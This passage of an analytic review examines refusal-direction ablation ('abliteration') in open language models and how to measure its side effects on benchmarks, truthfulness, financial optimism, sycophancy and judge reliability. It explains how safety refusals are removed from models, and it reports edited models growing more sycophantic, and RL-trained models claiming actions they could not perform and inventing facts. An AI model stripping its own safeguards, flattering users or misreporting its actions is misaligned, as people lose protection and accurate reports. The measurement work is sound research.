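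The difference probably arises because the first token of an answer is often a stock opening, such as "Here" or "Sure", that even a considerably damaged model can still produce. A program depends on hundreds of later tokens, which a check of the first token doesn't test.

None of these results shows whether the refusal direction matters more to a model's knowledge than any other direction would. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) provides the missing control for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives each model's original MMLU score and the change in points after two different ablations:

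| Model | Original score | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Removing the refusal direction changed the scores about as little as removing a random one, except in Qwen3-32B, whose score fell by 2.1 points. That fall could be chance, since the test had only 1,000 questions. But the test was undemanding, because the models could write at most four tokens. The software took the first letter from A to D as the answer. This scoring may have missed some correct answers, since Qwen3-14B scored lower than the smaller Qwen3-8B before any edit.

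### Is mathematics especially fragile?

Young concluded from the 2025 results that mathematical reasoning is the ability most sensitive to abliteration, and suggested that the parts of a model that handle mathematics may overlap with those that represent refusal.

The claim depends heavily on the search-based edit of Yi. The other eight edits lowered GSM8K by 0.7 points on average and MMLU by 0.4, a difference well within the noise. The overlap explanation also fits Yi poorly. If its refusal direction carried mathematical information, the single-pass tools should have damaged its arithmetic too, but they changed its score by +1.51 and −0.38 points. Those tools may have removed less of the direction or estimated a different one, but we can't tell without refusal counts for those edits.

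First-token KL divergence, the available measure of edit strength, doesn't support the alternative explanation that the search-based tool simply made a stronger edit. It was 0.248 for Yi but 0.317 for Mistral, which lost almost nothing on GSM8K. DeepSeek had the smallest value of the eight models measured, 0.043, and the second-largest loss. But this measure predicted damage poorly in the 2026 study, so the edit of Yi may still have been stronger in a way it didn't capture. The search favored edits that kept the first token stable, but it didn't measure changes to the rest of the answer, so it could have chosen an edit that damaged only later tokens.

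Answer format could also explain part of the drop. The 2025 comparison scored GSM8K by strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. If the edited Yi solved a problem but presented the result differently, its answer counted as wrong.

GSM8K scores vary greatly with how researchers run the test. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026) reports a score of 27.98 for the unedited Llama 2 13B, while Arditi and colleagues measured 35.6 for the same model. The edits changed scores much less. The 2026 method, which shifts activations on harmful prompts to match the distribution of those on harmless ones, lowered the model's GSM8K score by 0.98 points and left its ARC score unchanged. Arditi and colleagues' edit lowered its GSM8K score by 0.3 points.

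Young's 2026 study matched answers more flexibly, and none of its edits changed the GSM8K score by more than 8 points. This fits the format explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the study also used different models and edits. Rescoring Yi's original solutions with the flexible rule would be an easy way to show whether the explanation is right.

The edit may also have changed how much of its working Yi wrote out. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) tested an unedited Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with instructions ranging from skipping steps to showing all its work. The model made the fewest errors when its solutions were of intermediate length. An edit that makes a model much terser or wordier could therefore lower its score without harming its arithmetic. Young did not compare the lengths of the solutions, so there is no direct evidence that this happened with Yi.

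Chance in the choice of test questions can't explain a drop more than ten times the standard error. It can explain most of the other changes in the table, including the apparent gain of 1.51 points. But the standard error doesn't cover the randomness of the search, and Young ran each edit in the 2025 comparison only once. In the 2026 study, Young repeated ten searches with a different random seed, and the share of harmful requests that the resulting models refused changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. If the effect on mathematics varies as much, another search on Yi might have found an edit that didn't lower its mathematics score.

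GSM8K may also magnify a general loss of ability, because an error in one step spoils every later one. Suppose each problem takes five steps and the model must get them all right. A score of 70.9 per cent then means the model gets each step right about 93 per cent of the time, and a score of 52.1 per cent means about 88 per cent. A loss of five or six points per step becomes almost 19 points on the test. However, Yi's scores on MMLU and HellaSwag fell by only about 1.5 points. A loss of that size on each step would lower the GSM8K score by between five and six points, so compounding probably explains less than a third of the drop.

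Results from other models suggest that mathematics scores do not always fall first. In 2024 results, Yi 34B scored lower on MMLU and WinoGrande after ablation but slightly higher on GSM8K. The clearest counterexample is the corrected edit of Gemma-4-31B, which lowered the model's HumanEval score by 53 points but apparently changed its GSM8K score by less than one point. The GSM8K figure is inferred from the average loss of 21.4 points, nearly all of which is explained by losses on the other four tests.

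This also counts against the idea that damage always shows first in long, exact answers, since GSM8K requires those too. Programming scores also depend on format, because the software must extract the code from the reply before running it, and one misplaced character can make a correct program fail. Young had to repair the software that extracted answers for MBPP. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one from 2025: a bad edit can severely damage one ability while sparing others, and which ability it damages depends on the model and the edit.

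### Reasoning models and long tasks

Most of these measurements involve short answers. In the 2026 study, Young turned off the reasoning mode of the Qwen models that have one, so the results don't describe those models in normal use. Winninger argues that loss on ordinary text is a poor check for models that depend on long chains of thought. For that reason, the models reasoned in full on the MMLU test that showed the unexplained drop in Qwen3-14B.

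GPT-OSS-20B often failed to finish its responses after Yamaguchi and colleagues removed one of its two refusal directions. This is the clearest sign that long outputs can fail even when short answers don't. A test that asks for a single letter would have missed the failure because it doesn't require the model to finish a long piece of reasoning.

None of these studies tested edited models on agentic tasks, in which a model plans, uses tools and acts over many steps. Errors can compound over those steps, so even a small loss of accuracy could matter. If a task takes 500 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each step right will succeed 61 per cent of the time. With a 99.8 per cent chance per step, it will succeed 37 per cent of the time. No test described here could detect such a small change in accuracy per step. Real agents can notice and correct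 many of their mistakes, so the actual loss might be much smaller. But scores on MMLU and GSM8K are weak evidence about agentic tasks either way.

### Careful and careless edits

A well-chosen edit of one direction typically lowers a model's score by less than a point on MMLU and about a point on GSM8K, which is close to the smallest change the tests can detect. This estimate rests mainly on the 2024 models and the single-pass edits from 2025, but the losses can be as small in newer models. Young also tested eight edited versions, published by other people, of five models from the 2026 study. Their average scores stayed within a point of the originals, and four of them refused less than the best of Young's own edits of the same model. Removing more of the behaviour therefore doesn't have to lower scores further. However, the published versions are probably a favourable sample, because people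 tend to release the edits that turned out well.

The people or search software that produced the damaging edits accepted them after checking refusals and the first token of the answer. The edited versions of Yi-1.5 9B and Gemma-4-31B would have failed a simple check of whole answers to arithmetic or programming questions. The damage such a check can prevent justifies the computing time. It would still miss much of the rewording of ordinary answers that Dang and Ngo measured, since a reworded answer can get the same score.

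Even a search that checks each edit for side effects may not find an acceptable one. For Gemma-4-31B, Young's search tried 100 versions of the edit based on the difference in means. Every version with a first-token KL divergence below 3, which is thirty times the limit, left nearly all refusals in place. Refusals fell only in versions with higher divergence, whose predictions were already far from the original model's.

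## Measured effects on truthfulness, confidence and social behaviour

A careful edit barely changes scores for knowledge and reasoning, but one score in the 2024 results fell in every model. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because they believe a popular myth. Arditi and colleagues gave it to their 13 chat models before and after weight orthogonalisation, with these results for the largest model in each family:

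| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47.1 | 44.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | 55.4 | 51.9 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.8 | 51.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.8 | 59.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 56.4 | 55.0 | −1.4 |

All 13 models' scores fell, by an average of 3.2 points, which is four times the average fall on GSM8K. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all 13 would fall about once in 8,000 tries. In every family, the smaller models lost more than the larger ones. For example, Qwen 1.8B lost 4.6 points and Qwen 72B lost 1.4.

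General damage from the edit is unlikely to explain the drop in TruthfulQA scores. Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, the two models that also lost points on other tests, dropped by 3.7 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, close to the average. The largest drops were in Yi 6B (5.9 points) and Gemma 2B (5.4), whose other scores all moved by less than two points. The rise in loss on a model's own answers has a rank correlation of 0.47 with the drop on TruthfulQA, which is too weak to rule out chance with 13 models.

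Later studies support the finding only in part. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* reports that Llama 2 13B's TruthfulQA score fell by 2.2 points, but its method isn't directional ablation. The method also lowered the model's ARC score by 2.2 points and its GSM8K score by 6.6, so the TruthfulQA drop wasn't unusually large. These figures correct the smaller changes given earlier.

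Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of removing refusal from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: abliteration, fine-tuning on harmful answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers the model writes itself. All three brought compliance close to the maximum. On tests of truthfulness and socially sensitive topics, fine-tuning did the most damage in both models. Abliteration generally did an intermediate amount of damage, which differed between the models. It changed scores on five tests of science and common sense by at most 1.2 points, so the pattern looks similar to the one from 2024.

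### Why the truthfulness score falls

Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test comes close to topics that models refuse to discuss, since its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. They give the example of a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B answered that there is no conclusive evidence that UFOs are alien ships. The edited model answered that this was "the eternal question" and that there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth.

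Neither answer is a refusal, and lost refusals alone probably can't explain the fall. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted stock refusal phrases in models' answers to 14,000 TruthfulQA prompts. Before any further training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 184 of them, or 1.3 per cent, and GPT-4o refused 130. The Llama model refused 633 of 14,000 medical exam prompts. Even if every refusal had counted as truthful and was then replaced by a false answer, a model with a refusal rate of 1.3 per cent would lose only 1.3 points. The 2024 models may have been more prone to refuse, but the scoring didn't allow refusals.

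Arditi and colleagues used the settings of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that scored TruthfulQA from probabilities. Each question comes with a list of true and false answers, and the score is the share of the model's probability that goes to the true ones. If a model gives two true answers 30 and 25 per cent and two false ones 25 and 20 per cent, it scores 55. If an edit then moves three points from the true answers to the false ones, the score falls to 52, though the model may still rank a true answer first. The benchmark averages these scores, so a fall of three points could come from small shifts on nearly every question or from large reversals on a few.

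The leaderboard also left out the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message to a chat model. Arditi and colleagues note elsewhere that some chat models behave poorly without it. Both versions of each model were tested without the formatting, so its absence doesn't explain the difference between them, but the edit might have a different effect in an ordinary conversation.

The explanation about sensitive topics could still hold in a weaker form. A question about a conspiracy may produce a large component along the refusal direction even when the model answers it, and removing that component may remove some of the model's scepticism. If so, the score should fall more on conspiracies and stereotypes than on less sensitive categories such as nutrition. Arditi and colleagues publish only the overall scores, which don't show whether this happens.

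They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safety training lowered its TruthfulQA score. This suggests that the score falls when a model stops refusing, whatever the method. Kabir and Tiganj provide some evidence against this. After reinforcement learning, their Qwen model complied with nearly all harmful requests but stayed comparatively close to the original on truthfulness. The same training reduced Llama's truthfulness more.

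Another possibility is that edited models have become more likely to assert falsehoods, but two published examples from two models are too few to settle the question. The UFO answer fits this explanation. The other example doesn't, because when the edited Llama 3 70B was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that there was none and explained how we know the Earth is round.

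The models that Kabir and Tiganj trained by reinforcement learning did acquire a habit of this kind. They claimed to have completed actions they could not perform and invented facts about things that don't exist. However, their training rewarded compliance directly, which ablation does not do.

Ablation might also affect whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined whether models represent declining a question separately from getting it wrong. Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, while a Qwen model declined 1.7 per cent. In the Llama model, a linear probe could distinguish right from wrong answers even when declined questions were excluded. A second probe detected whether the model declined, 18.4 points more accurately than the best prediction from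 the text of the question. The two signals were therefore separate in Llama, but not clearly so in Qwen3.

If a refusal direction overlaps with the signal for declining, removing it could make the model guess where it would have said "I don't know". The size of this effect would then depend on the model family. This is conjecture, because the study measured these signals without removing them, and declining for lack of knowledge may involve a different direction from declining a harmful request.

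The fall in TruthfulQA scores after ablation is too consistent to dismiss. But the benchmark measures how models divide their probability between prepared answers, so the scores don't show how often edited models say false things.

### Stock forecasts with nothing to refuse

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two original models with an edited version of each, and avoided the problem of sensitive topics by choosing a task that the models never refused. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and had to bet on whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. It received a fixed set of analysts' reports and the transcript of a debate between optimists and pessimists. Each model made five decisions for each of 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, which gave 21,600 decisions across the four models.

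Weekly share price movements are close to random, so skill can't give one version of a model a lasting advantage. If two versions get the same evidence and one consistently predicts a rise more often, the difference must come from bias.

The models were Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixtures of experts, and the edited versions came from a single publisher. Besides the bet, each reply had to contain a time horizon, a list of risks, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a "confession", one sentence arguing against the model's own decision. The table gives the edited version's average minus the original's, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the main result:

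| Measure | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) | Preregistered, confirmed |
| Decisions with confidence of 0.45 or less | 0.00 points | −0.15 points | Preregistered, not confirmed |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | −0.95 | −2.17 | Preregistered, but treated as exploratory |
| Concessive words, such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 | Exploratory |
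| Average confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
| Length of confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |
| Bets with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points | Exploratory |

Fafuła preregistered three hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. The first was that the edited models would be more optimistic, and both were. The second was that the original models would more often report very low confidence. Almost no decisions by any model fell below the chosen threshold, so Fafuła counts this hypothesis as unconfirmed. With a threshold of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data, the share of low-confidence decisions in Gemma rose from 16 to 30 per cent after the edit, the opposite of the prediction.

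The third hypothesis was that the edited models would express less doubt. The plan required the list of doubt words to be fixed before the run, but Fafuła completed it only afterwards and so reports the result as exploratory. The result depends on which words are counted. Both edited models used fewer words for risk and uncertainty but more words of concession. When both kinds are counted together, expressions of doubt became more common in Gemma and less common in Qwen.

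The increase in optimism is large enough to matter. A shift of 12.2 points is equivalent to switching about 130 of the 1,080 combinations of company and week from a fall to a rise. For Qwen, the equivalent is about 80. In every version, the five decisions on each combination were unanimous in 91 to 95 per cent of cases, so the edit made the models predict rises more often without making their decisions less consistent.

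The edited models were more optimistic than the unedited ones even in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen. The market rose overall, with the index of large companies gaining 15.4 per cent, but both versions of each model were tested over the same period. The difference was positive in 16 of the 18 weeks for each family and appeared among both large and medium-sized companies.

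Optimism did not improve the models' investment returns. On large companies, the edited Gemma's bets gained an average of 0.57 per cent in rising weeks and lost an average of 0.61 per cent in falling weeks, while the original Gemma's average return stayed near zero in both.

The models also showed little sign of general damage. Every reply from every version had the required format, and the two Qwen versions scored the same on the other instruction-following checks. The edited Gemma was slightly less precise. When asked what would change its mind, it named a concrete price or level in 85 per cent of replies, compared with 95 per cent before the edit.

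Fafuła argues that the edit did not simply remove a restraint on the models' answers, because the models had refused nothing and a general loosening should have raised confidence in both families. The first argument rules out lost refusals as the explanation, but the edit could still have reduced caution, since a model may represent degrees of caution along the refusal direction and still answer. The second argument depends on a fall of less than 0.01 in Gemma's average confidence. The interval excludes zero, but "opposite directions" mainly means that Qwen became much more confident and Gemma did not.

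The number of decisions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The confidence intervals account for variation between weeks but not between edits, and the study has only two edits. If an edit were as likely to make a model more pessimistic as more optimistic, both edits would match the prediction by chance a quarter of the time. Repeating an edit can change its results considerably, as Young found for refusal by repeating the searches. The publisher's exact procedure isn't public, so the edited models may also differ from the originals by more than one removed direction.

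Fafuła also notes that the work has one author and one source of edited models, and that it uses one task, one role and one language, Polish. Only a different task could show whether the optimism is specific to finance or part of a general positivity. An earlier pilot had suggested that abliteration removed doubt, but it compared models with differently rounded weights, and the cleaner design overturned its main finding. It is too early to expect a rise in optimism in every edited model, but the result is a good reason to test edited models on decisions.

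### Sycophancy, user retention and moral judgement

If the edit makes models more positive in general, it might also make them more agreeable towards users. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on this in *SteeringSafety*. They edited Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to suppress refusal, hallucination or bias, then tested each edited model on 18 datasets covering safety-related behaviour and reasoning.

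Four of the checks concern social behaviour: sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits, and prolonging a conversation unnecessarily (user retention). The models write free-form answers, and GPT-4o judges whether each one shows the behaviour. Suppressing refusal made sycophancy and user retention significantly worse, which was its most consistent side effect. Effects on moral judgement and on agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups ranged from severe deterioration in Llama to almost none in Qwen. The largest loss in moral judgement was 26 per cent. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 per cent on average, whichever behaviour the researchers targeted.

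Siu and colleagues summarise side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y'_d-y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after the edit and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target. If four scores change by +6, −2, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement is the square root of 40/4, or about 3.2. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement raises the number as much as a loss does, and random variation raises it too.

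Many of their published averages combine five methods, and only two of these are ablations. One is plain directional ablation at every layer. The other is the affine edit of Marshall and colleagues, applied at one layer. The other three add a multiple of a direction and differ in how they estimate it and where they add it. The table shows the effect on refusal divided by the entanglement, so a higher number means more of the intended change for each unit of side effects:

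| Method | Type | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | Ablation | – | 6.70 | 4.62 |
| Affine edit | Ablation | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| Difference in means, from multiple-choice pairs | Addition | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Principal component, one layer | Addition | −0.25 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Principal component, several layers | Addition | −0.73 | −0.29 | 0.31 |

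The additive methods had far less effect on refusal per unit of side effects, so an average over all five methods is a poor guide to ablation. We can instead estimate ablation's side effects from the ratios. In Llama and Qwen, both ablations closed more than half, and at most all, of the gap between the original compliance rate and full compliance. For plain ablation, the typical change on other datasets must therefore have been 7 to 15 points in Llama and 11 to 22 in Qwen. For the affine edit, it must have been 6 to 13 points in Llama and 5 to 10 in Qwen. In Qwen, the affine edit evidently disturbed other behaviour less than plain ablation did, perhaps because it acted at only one layer.

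These changes are large compared with the fraction of a point that MMLU scores usually lose. Part of the difference may come from the type of test. A multiple-choice answer stays the same unless the edit changes which option the model picks, while a judge reads every word of a free-form answer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* found that removing even a random direction reworded most of a model's responses. Some of these rewordings will change a judge's verdict by chance. But chance should make as many answers less sycophantic as more sycophantic, so it can't easily explain why sycophancy got worse in model after model.

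The researchers normally discarded any edit whose KL divergence on ordinary prompts exceeded the limit used by Arditi and colleagues. Without this filter, the edits suppressed refusal more strongly, but entanglement often more than doubled. A conditional edit, which acts only on prompts that resemble the target, kept the stronger suppression and brought entanglement back to near its filtered level. Although the filter limited entanglement, it didn't prevent the rise in sycophancy. In additional tests on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, suppressing refusal again affected social behaviour the most.

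A general tendency to agree could explain several of these results. An agreeable model would flatter users, accept the premise of the UFO question and perhaps side with the optimists in a debate about shares. Zhao and colleagues also saw a tendency to answer "Certainly" when they subtracted a refusal direction, which would fit this explanation. But none of these studies tested the idea directly, and it doesn't explain why confidence rose in only one of Fafuła's models.

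### This direction or any edit of its size

The side effects might come from removing the refusal direction in particular, from losing refusal by any means, or from any edit that changes the activations by the same amount.

Kabir and Tiganj found that the side effects of removing refusal depend on the method. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and abliteration produced almost equally compliant models, but the models differed when asked to judge whether harmful requests broke safety rules. Their judgement collapsed after fine-tuning but stayed close to the original after reinforcement learning. After abliteration, it remained almost intact in Llama and deteriorated moderately in Qwen. Answers to personality questionnaires also shifted most after fine-tuning and more moderately after the other two methods.

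Edits aimed at other behaviours also have side effects. In Siu and colleagues' results, social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most whichever behaviour the researchers targeted, so these may be the easiest behaviours to disturb. The sign of the change depended on the edit. In Llama, one additive edit against hallucination improved some social behaviours. Another kind of edit against hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. A worsening of sycophancy in every model is harder to attribute to a general disturbance than shifts that change sign between models. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that unrelated features share space in the activations, but they say their analysis is descriptive, not causal.

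Editing other traits can also affect refusal. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy. They added the trait's direction to the activations during training, so that fine-tuning would encode less of the trait in the weights, and stopped adding it afterwards.

With the hallucination direction at its highest strength, the share of harmful requests that the models answered fell from 61.0 to 22.0 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. The models still hallucinated in at least 70 per cent of the test answers. The edit thus changed refusal more than hallucination, its intended target. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests.

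The sycophancy direction had smaller effects, which varied between safety tests. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent on one test and fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent on another. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once and used addition during training, so their figures can't be used to predict the effects of ablation. But they show that a model's behaviour can change a lot while its MMLU score stays stable.

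Fafuła and Siu and colleagues don't report repeating their tests after removing an unrelated direction, and Arditi and colleagues report no such control for TruthfulQA. Winninger did remove random directions, but measured only refusal. The random-direction results on MMLU from the previous section can't replace this control, because knowledge scores barely changed after removing either the learned direction or a random one.

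Ablating a random direction would also change the activations much less than ablating the refusal direction in some models. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, ablating a random direction removes about 0.02 per cent of an activation's squared length on average. Ablating the refusal direction at the last layer of Gemma-2-9B would remove about 19 per cent, based on its cosine with activations on ordinary prompts. If ablating a random direction left sycophancy unchanged in such a model, the refusal direction might be special, or the random edit might have been too small to matter. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ablate another learned direction, such as one for language or topic, that removes a similar share of the squared length on ordinary text.

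## How an edit is tested

To test an edit, researchers run the original and edited models on the same prompts and compare the results. The comparison is useful only if they can trace any difference to the removed direction, and if the tests are sensitive enough to detect a difference when there is one.

### Scoring the target behaviour

The easiest way to score refusal is to search each reply for stock phrases. Dang and Ngo used 21 of them, including "I cannot", "As an AI" and "Sorry". They counted a reply as a refusal if it was empty or contained one of the phrases in its first 200 characters. A phrase search gives the same result every time and anyone can check it, but it misclassifies some replies. It counts a story that begins "Sorry I'm late" as a refusal, and it counts gibberish and refusals that come after the first 200 characters as compliance.

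A judge model, a second language model that reads each reply and labels it, handles paraphrase better, but edited models can produce text that the judge's developers never planned for. Dang and Ngo gave two widely used safety judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama-Guard-3-8B, the same 240 replies from Gemma-2-9B after plain ablation. Half of the replies had collapsed into repetition. The HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7 per cent of these harmful and Llama-Guard 98.3 per cent, though the two agreed on the fluent replies. The HarmBench instructions require a clear and substantial example of the harmful behaviour, and a page of "Here Here Here" does not meet that requirement. Llama-Guard had no such instruction, and its labels may have been based on the request.

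This disagreement created a large false result. As classified by Llama-Guard, Gemma-2-9B complied with 64.8 per cent of harmful requests after plain ablation and only 18.4 per cent after ablation of the centred direction. When Dang and Ngo counted collapsed replies as failures, the figures became 15.8 and 17.3 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. Their compression test for collapse skips replies shorter than 200 bytes and can't detect nonsense that doesn't repeat, so someone still has to read a sample of the replies.

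A general-purpose language model can be very poor at noticing broken text, and a classifier trained to notice one kind can miss most of another. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes models made to imitate the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. Two experts labelled the output, and at least one of them marked 52 answers as machine failures. A language model acting as judge found 2 of the 52. A classifier trained for this purpose found 16, although it had recognised 254 of 255 machine failures in earlier tests. Nearly all of those earlier failures came from models with disabled components, like the classifier's training examples, whereas the 52 came from models with a direction added to their activations.

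The same classifier had also helped choose the layer and strength for adding each direction. On the prompts used for that choice, it labelled all 14 answers aimed at one type of aphasia as successes, but the experts called 9 of them machine failures. Anyone who uses a judge's score to search for an edit therefore needs a different judge for the final test.

Even on fluent text, a judge's mistakes change the size of the measured effect. Suppose a judge labels 70 per cent of sad stories as sad, and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the others as sad. If an edit reduces the true share of sad stories from 100 to 50 per cent, the share labelled sad falls from 70 to 37.5 per cent. In general, the measured change is the true change multiplied by the difference between the two rates, here 0.65, provided the edit doesn't alter either rate.

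Dang and Ngo checked their emotion judge on 160 labelled stories and found it 65.6 per cent accurate, where guessing would give about 8 per cent. On unedited stories it detected the requested emotion between 57 and 93 per cent of the time. These errors are too small to explain why their full-strength edit had so little effect on tone. Even corrected for the lowest detection rate, the measured fall of 2.9 points would be only five or six points.

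Judges also respond to hints about what the researcher expects. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the judges saw a description of what each test item was meant to probe. When they judged 216 responses again with the same instructions, they repeated the original label 96.3 per cent of the time. Without the description, they repeated it 86.6 per cent of the time. A judge should therefore not know which replies come from the edited model. A difference of three or four points between two runs may also reflect only the judge's inconsistency.

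Human raters need similar precautions. The two aphasia experts agreed on 80 per cent of answers when they worked separately. After they compared notes, one changed 46 labels, all to match the other's, which would have raised their agreement to 96 per cent. The researchers used the labels from before the discussion.

### Random directions and other controls

A behaviour can become rarer after ablation even if the direction had little to do with it, because some behaviours stop after almost any disturbance to the model. The standard check is a random-direction control, which repeats the edit with a randomly chosen direction. In one 2026 study this control supported the result of an ablation, but in another, random directions had almost the same effect as the direction being tested.

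*From Behavior to Mechanism* looked at requests with a mildly uncomfortable premise, such as drafting an unkind message. Llama-3.3-70B answered 42 of 100 with a clarifying question instead of doing the task. The study estimated a direction for this habit from half of the requests and ablated it on the other half, then exchanged the halves and repeated the experiment:

| Edit | Clarifying questions, first half | Clarifying questions, second half | Replies with changed wording |
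|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 | – |
| Random direction | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 42 and 44 of 50 |
| Estimated direction | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 | All |

Only removing the estimated direction made clarifying questions much rarer. The estimates from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result didn't depend on one lucky sample of requests. The study also added the direction at one layer in seven amounts, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the share of clarifying questions rose at every step, from 0 to 86 per cent. General damage to the model would be unlikely to reduce the questions when the sign is negative and increase them when it is positive.

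*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reached a very different result. The researchers disabled attention heads until a model's version of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, resembled aphasic speech. They then ablated the direction for that kind of speech at every layer to see whether this would undo the damage. In 53 of 54 cases, their classifier no longer detected the targeted kind of speech, but ablating each of three random directions had the same result in 50 or 51 cases. The classifier also labelled 52 of the 53 new answers machine failures, so the model hadn't recovered its normal speech in those cases.

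The two behaviours differed in how easily a disturbance could end them. The aphasia researchers had looked for the smallest set of heads that kept the classifier's score above 0.5, so restoring any one head brought the score back to 0.5 or below, and almost any further edit would do the same. Clarifying questions were much more stable. The random edit changed the label of only four replies in the first half and none in the second.

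Neither study made the random removal the same size as the real one, so ablating the estimated direction may have removed much more from the activations. The aphasia study addressed this with a second test that added vectors of equal length instead of removing anything. Adding the relevant direction undid the damage 95 per cent of the time, and adding random directions did so 91 per cent of the time, so the effect was mostly unspecific. There is no such test for the clarifying questions. The random edit shows that rewording alone doesn't stop them, but a much larger edit in an irrelevant direction might, although the experiment with seven amounts makes this less likely.

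Researchers should compare the edit with ablations of more than one random direction, as well as with a learned control direction that removes a similar share of each activation's squared length. If the real direction were no different from 20 random ones, ablating it would have the largest effect 1 time in 21, or just under 5 per cent of the time. With a single random direction, it would have the larger effect half the time.

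### KL divergence and untested prompts

KL divergence is the most common summary of how much an edit disturbs a model. At one position in a text it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t} p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $t$ and $q_t$ is the edited model's. Suppose the text so far is "The film was" and only three tokens are possible:

| Token | Original | Edited | Contribution |
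|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.243 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.086 |
| terrible | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |

The contributions add up to 0.088. The total is 0 if the two models assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Swapping the models gives 0.092, so anyone reporting the figure has to state which model comes first.

Young's limit of 0.1 on the divergence at the first token of an answer allows a noticeable change. If a model begins its answer to a question with "Yes" half the time, an edit can raise this to 71 per cent before reaching the limit. A rise of 21 points would be a major finding in a test of whether the model agrees with its users too readily.

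Averaging over many prompts can hide more changes. The overall average weights each type of prompt by its share of the set, so if medical questions make up 1 per cent of the set, their average can be up to 100 times the overall one. For example, an overall value of 0.05 could come from a value of 5 on medical questions and 0 on everything else. The overall value puts no limit on the value for types of prompt that aren't in the set.

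This is the problem of distribution shift, in which the texts a model is given in use differ from those in the test. The "ordinary prompts" in these studies are mostly short English instructions. A low divergence on them can't rule out a change in the model's output in Polish, in a long conversation or after an unusual system prompt. Siu and colleagues found more sycophancy even among edits that had passed a KL filter. Fafuła's stock-picking task, which uses long Polish prompts and forces the model to bet, is also very different from the prompts in a typical filter.

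Some side effects appear only on prompts that involve the target behaviour. KL divergence is of little use for detecting them, because a successful edit has to change the output on those prompts, and a high value is therefore expected with or without side effects.

The result also depends on which tokens are measured. The divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at every token, averaged over answers that the original model writes. An edit with a divergence of 0.01 at each of 300 tokens has a total of 3, but a test of the first token alone gives 0.01. Young's damaged models passed a first-token test but failed at programming. If someone intends to use an edit, it is sensible to report the divergence over whole answers and separately for each type of prompt, including the kinds of text the model will process in use.

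### Multiple choice and free-form answers

Dang and Ngo tested eight models with three versions of a last-layer edit, and no average MMLU score moved by more than 0.7 points. In Gemma-2-2B, plain ablation raised the score from 56.4 to 57.1 but changed 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to ordinary requests.

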